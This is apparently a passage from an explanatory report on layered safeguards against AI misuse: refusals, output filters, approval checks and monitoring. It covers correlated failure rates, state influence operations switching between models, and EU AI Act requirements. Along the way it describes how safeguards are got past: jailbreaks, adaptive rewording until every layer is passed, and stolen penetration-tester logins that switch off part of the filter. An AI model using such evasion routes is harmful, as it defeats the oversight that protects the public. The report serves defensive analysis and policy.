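| Account check | No approval covers the request | The user has approval for penetration testing | The request needs no approval |
| Model | Refuses, unless a jailbreak succeeds | Writes the exploit | Writes the comments |
| Output filter | Blocks any harmful reply | Recognises the exploit but allows it because of the approval | Finds nothing prohibited |
| Monitoring | Sends the account for review and a possible ban | Looks for signs of an unauthorised attack | Links the comments to a network of fake accounts, which the company bans |
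| Deciding control | Output filter, if the model fails to refuse | Source check | Usage monitoring |

Astra refuses the weapon request no matter who sends it. In OpenAI's tests of the model's own responses, Astra handled 99.8% of the most severe biology requests safely. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, a probe can pause the reply while a second check determines whether it is harmful.

An outside test of Astra with its safeguards was less reassuring. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio had noted in its earlier test that the answers that get through vary in risk, so some of them may have been of little use for a weapon.

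The response to a request for the exploit depends on whether the user has been approved. An ordinary Anthropic customer who asked Opus 5 for it would get an answer from a weaker model or no answer. An account that OpenAI considered higher risk would be refused, and could also lose help with tasks that ordinary users may request. Monitoring is still necessary because the server's owner may not have agreed to the test.

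The 200 comments are harder to judge. A batch that large is suspicious, but a company testing moderation software or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda might send the same request. Any deception shows in the user's other activity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks of ChatGPT accounts, both likely Chinese. One often asked for a set number of short, colloquial comments, while the other posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

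Users in the second network also asked for code to automate logins on several social media sites, and uploaded a report on setting up accounts that could escape detection. OpenAI found posts from both networks on X, under accounts that were probably fake, and banned the ChatGPT accounts. Its models had already stopped part of the work by refusing to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. The bans came after the networks had begun posting, but most of the posts that OpenAI identified got little or no visible engagement.

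### When a second layer helps

Suppose two controls each miss 10% of harmful attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, the first misses 100. If the second fails for unrelated reasons, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attempts get past both. If both miss exactly the same attempts, all 100 get through and the second adds no protection.

Most pairs of controls fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share *m* of attempts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

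*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037, or 3.7%, almost four times the 1% for independent failures.

Adding controls also blocks more honest users. If two controls each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and either can block a request alone, together they block between 1% and 2%. The total is near 2% when their mistakes are unrelated, so the independence that helps against attackers also means more harmless requests are blocked.

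Controls tend to fail together when they share training data or a policy, or lack the same fact. For example, ten filters that read the same dating message would all miss the scam. To reduce shared failures, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier worked well together because they tended to make different mistakes.

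The 1% figure also assumes that attackers do not adapt. An attacker can keep changing a request until it gets past every layer, so testing the whole system is more informative than multiplying miss rates. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra's safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its internal testers often had an advantage over outside attackers because they could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies.

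Connecting controls can make them fail together. Approval for penetration testing turns off part of the filter, so someone who steals an approved tester's login gets past both the source check and that part of the filter. Only monitoring and the filter's other blocks still apply.

### Moving to another model

However well a company combines its controls, a user can go to another provider or run a model privately. OpenAI has repeatedly found operations that used several models. In October 2025, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted a group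 that Anthropic later flagged.

When one model refuses a request, an operation may just switch to another tool. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. According to the ChatGPT user's reports, which OpenAI examined, the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

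Some people conclude that company controls will soon matter little. In June 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that threat actors would run their own models in 2026, and that the public would no longer learn about their activity from company reports.

By August 2026, that had only partly happened. The two Chinese networks in OpenAI's June report still used ChatGPT, although China's strategy for such operations emphasises local models, and OpenAI does not know why. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from Russia, where the company does not offer it. They wrote posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts.

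The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators sampled 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A filter on ChatGPT could not have stopped those articles, but the posts made with AI, a small part of the operation, led investigators to the website and a set of connected Telegram channels.

These cases do not show how many groups have left ChatGPT, because OpenAI can investigate only those that still use it or leave traces elsewhere. The effect of a block also depends on how much the user loses by leaving. Someone who wants 200 short comments loses almost nothing, so the main benefit of monitoring that kind of misuse is exposing it. The loss could be much greater for someone developing a biological weapon if, as Anthropic concluded about Fable 5, no other source offers the same help.

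That advantage may not last. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that other providers would soon offer many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones. But delaying attackers' access can still prevent harm. If vetted defenders have a model six months before attackers get an equivalent, they can use that time to find and repair flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. A delay helps less with biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to develop than a software patch.

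The futility argument is therefore strong for ordinary text and much weaker for rare capabilities. It also becomes stronger as those capabilities spread.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, those specific to the most capable models, but it does not prescribe a particular mix of filters, monitoring and source checks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Help with a biological weapon fits this definition of systemic risk well, but a single romance scam probably does not, because much weaker models can write the messages.

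Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that have not signed must still comply.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks. The chapter gives several examples of suitable measures, including filtering and monitoring inputs or outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. A company can choose among them, but it must also:

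- allow a safety margin for the possibility that someone gets round the safeguards;
- describe the safeguards and their limitations to the EU's AI Office;
- keep monitoring risks after release;
- give outside evaluators access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless it qualifies as similar to or safer than a model already shown to be safe.

If a company cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level, it may not release the model. A company does not have to meet the code's requirements for protecting a model from theft if people can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little.

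The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

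The EU's December ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images is more specific about safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as other systems if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards. Those safeguards must both prevent the material and correct reported misuse, so a provider that installs a filter but ignores complaints could still break the law.
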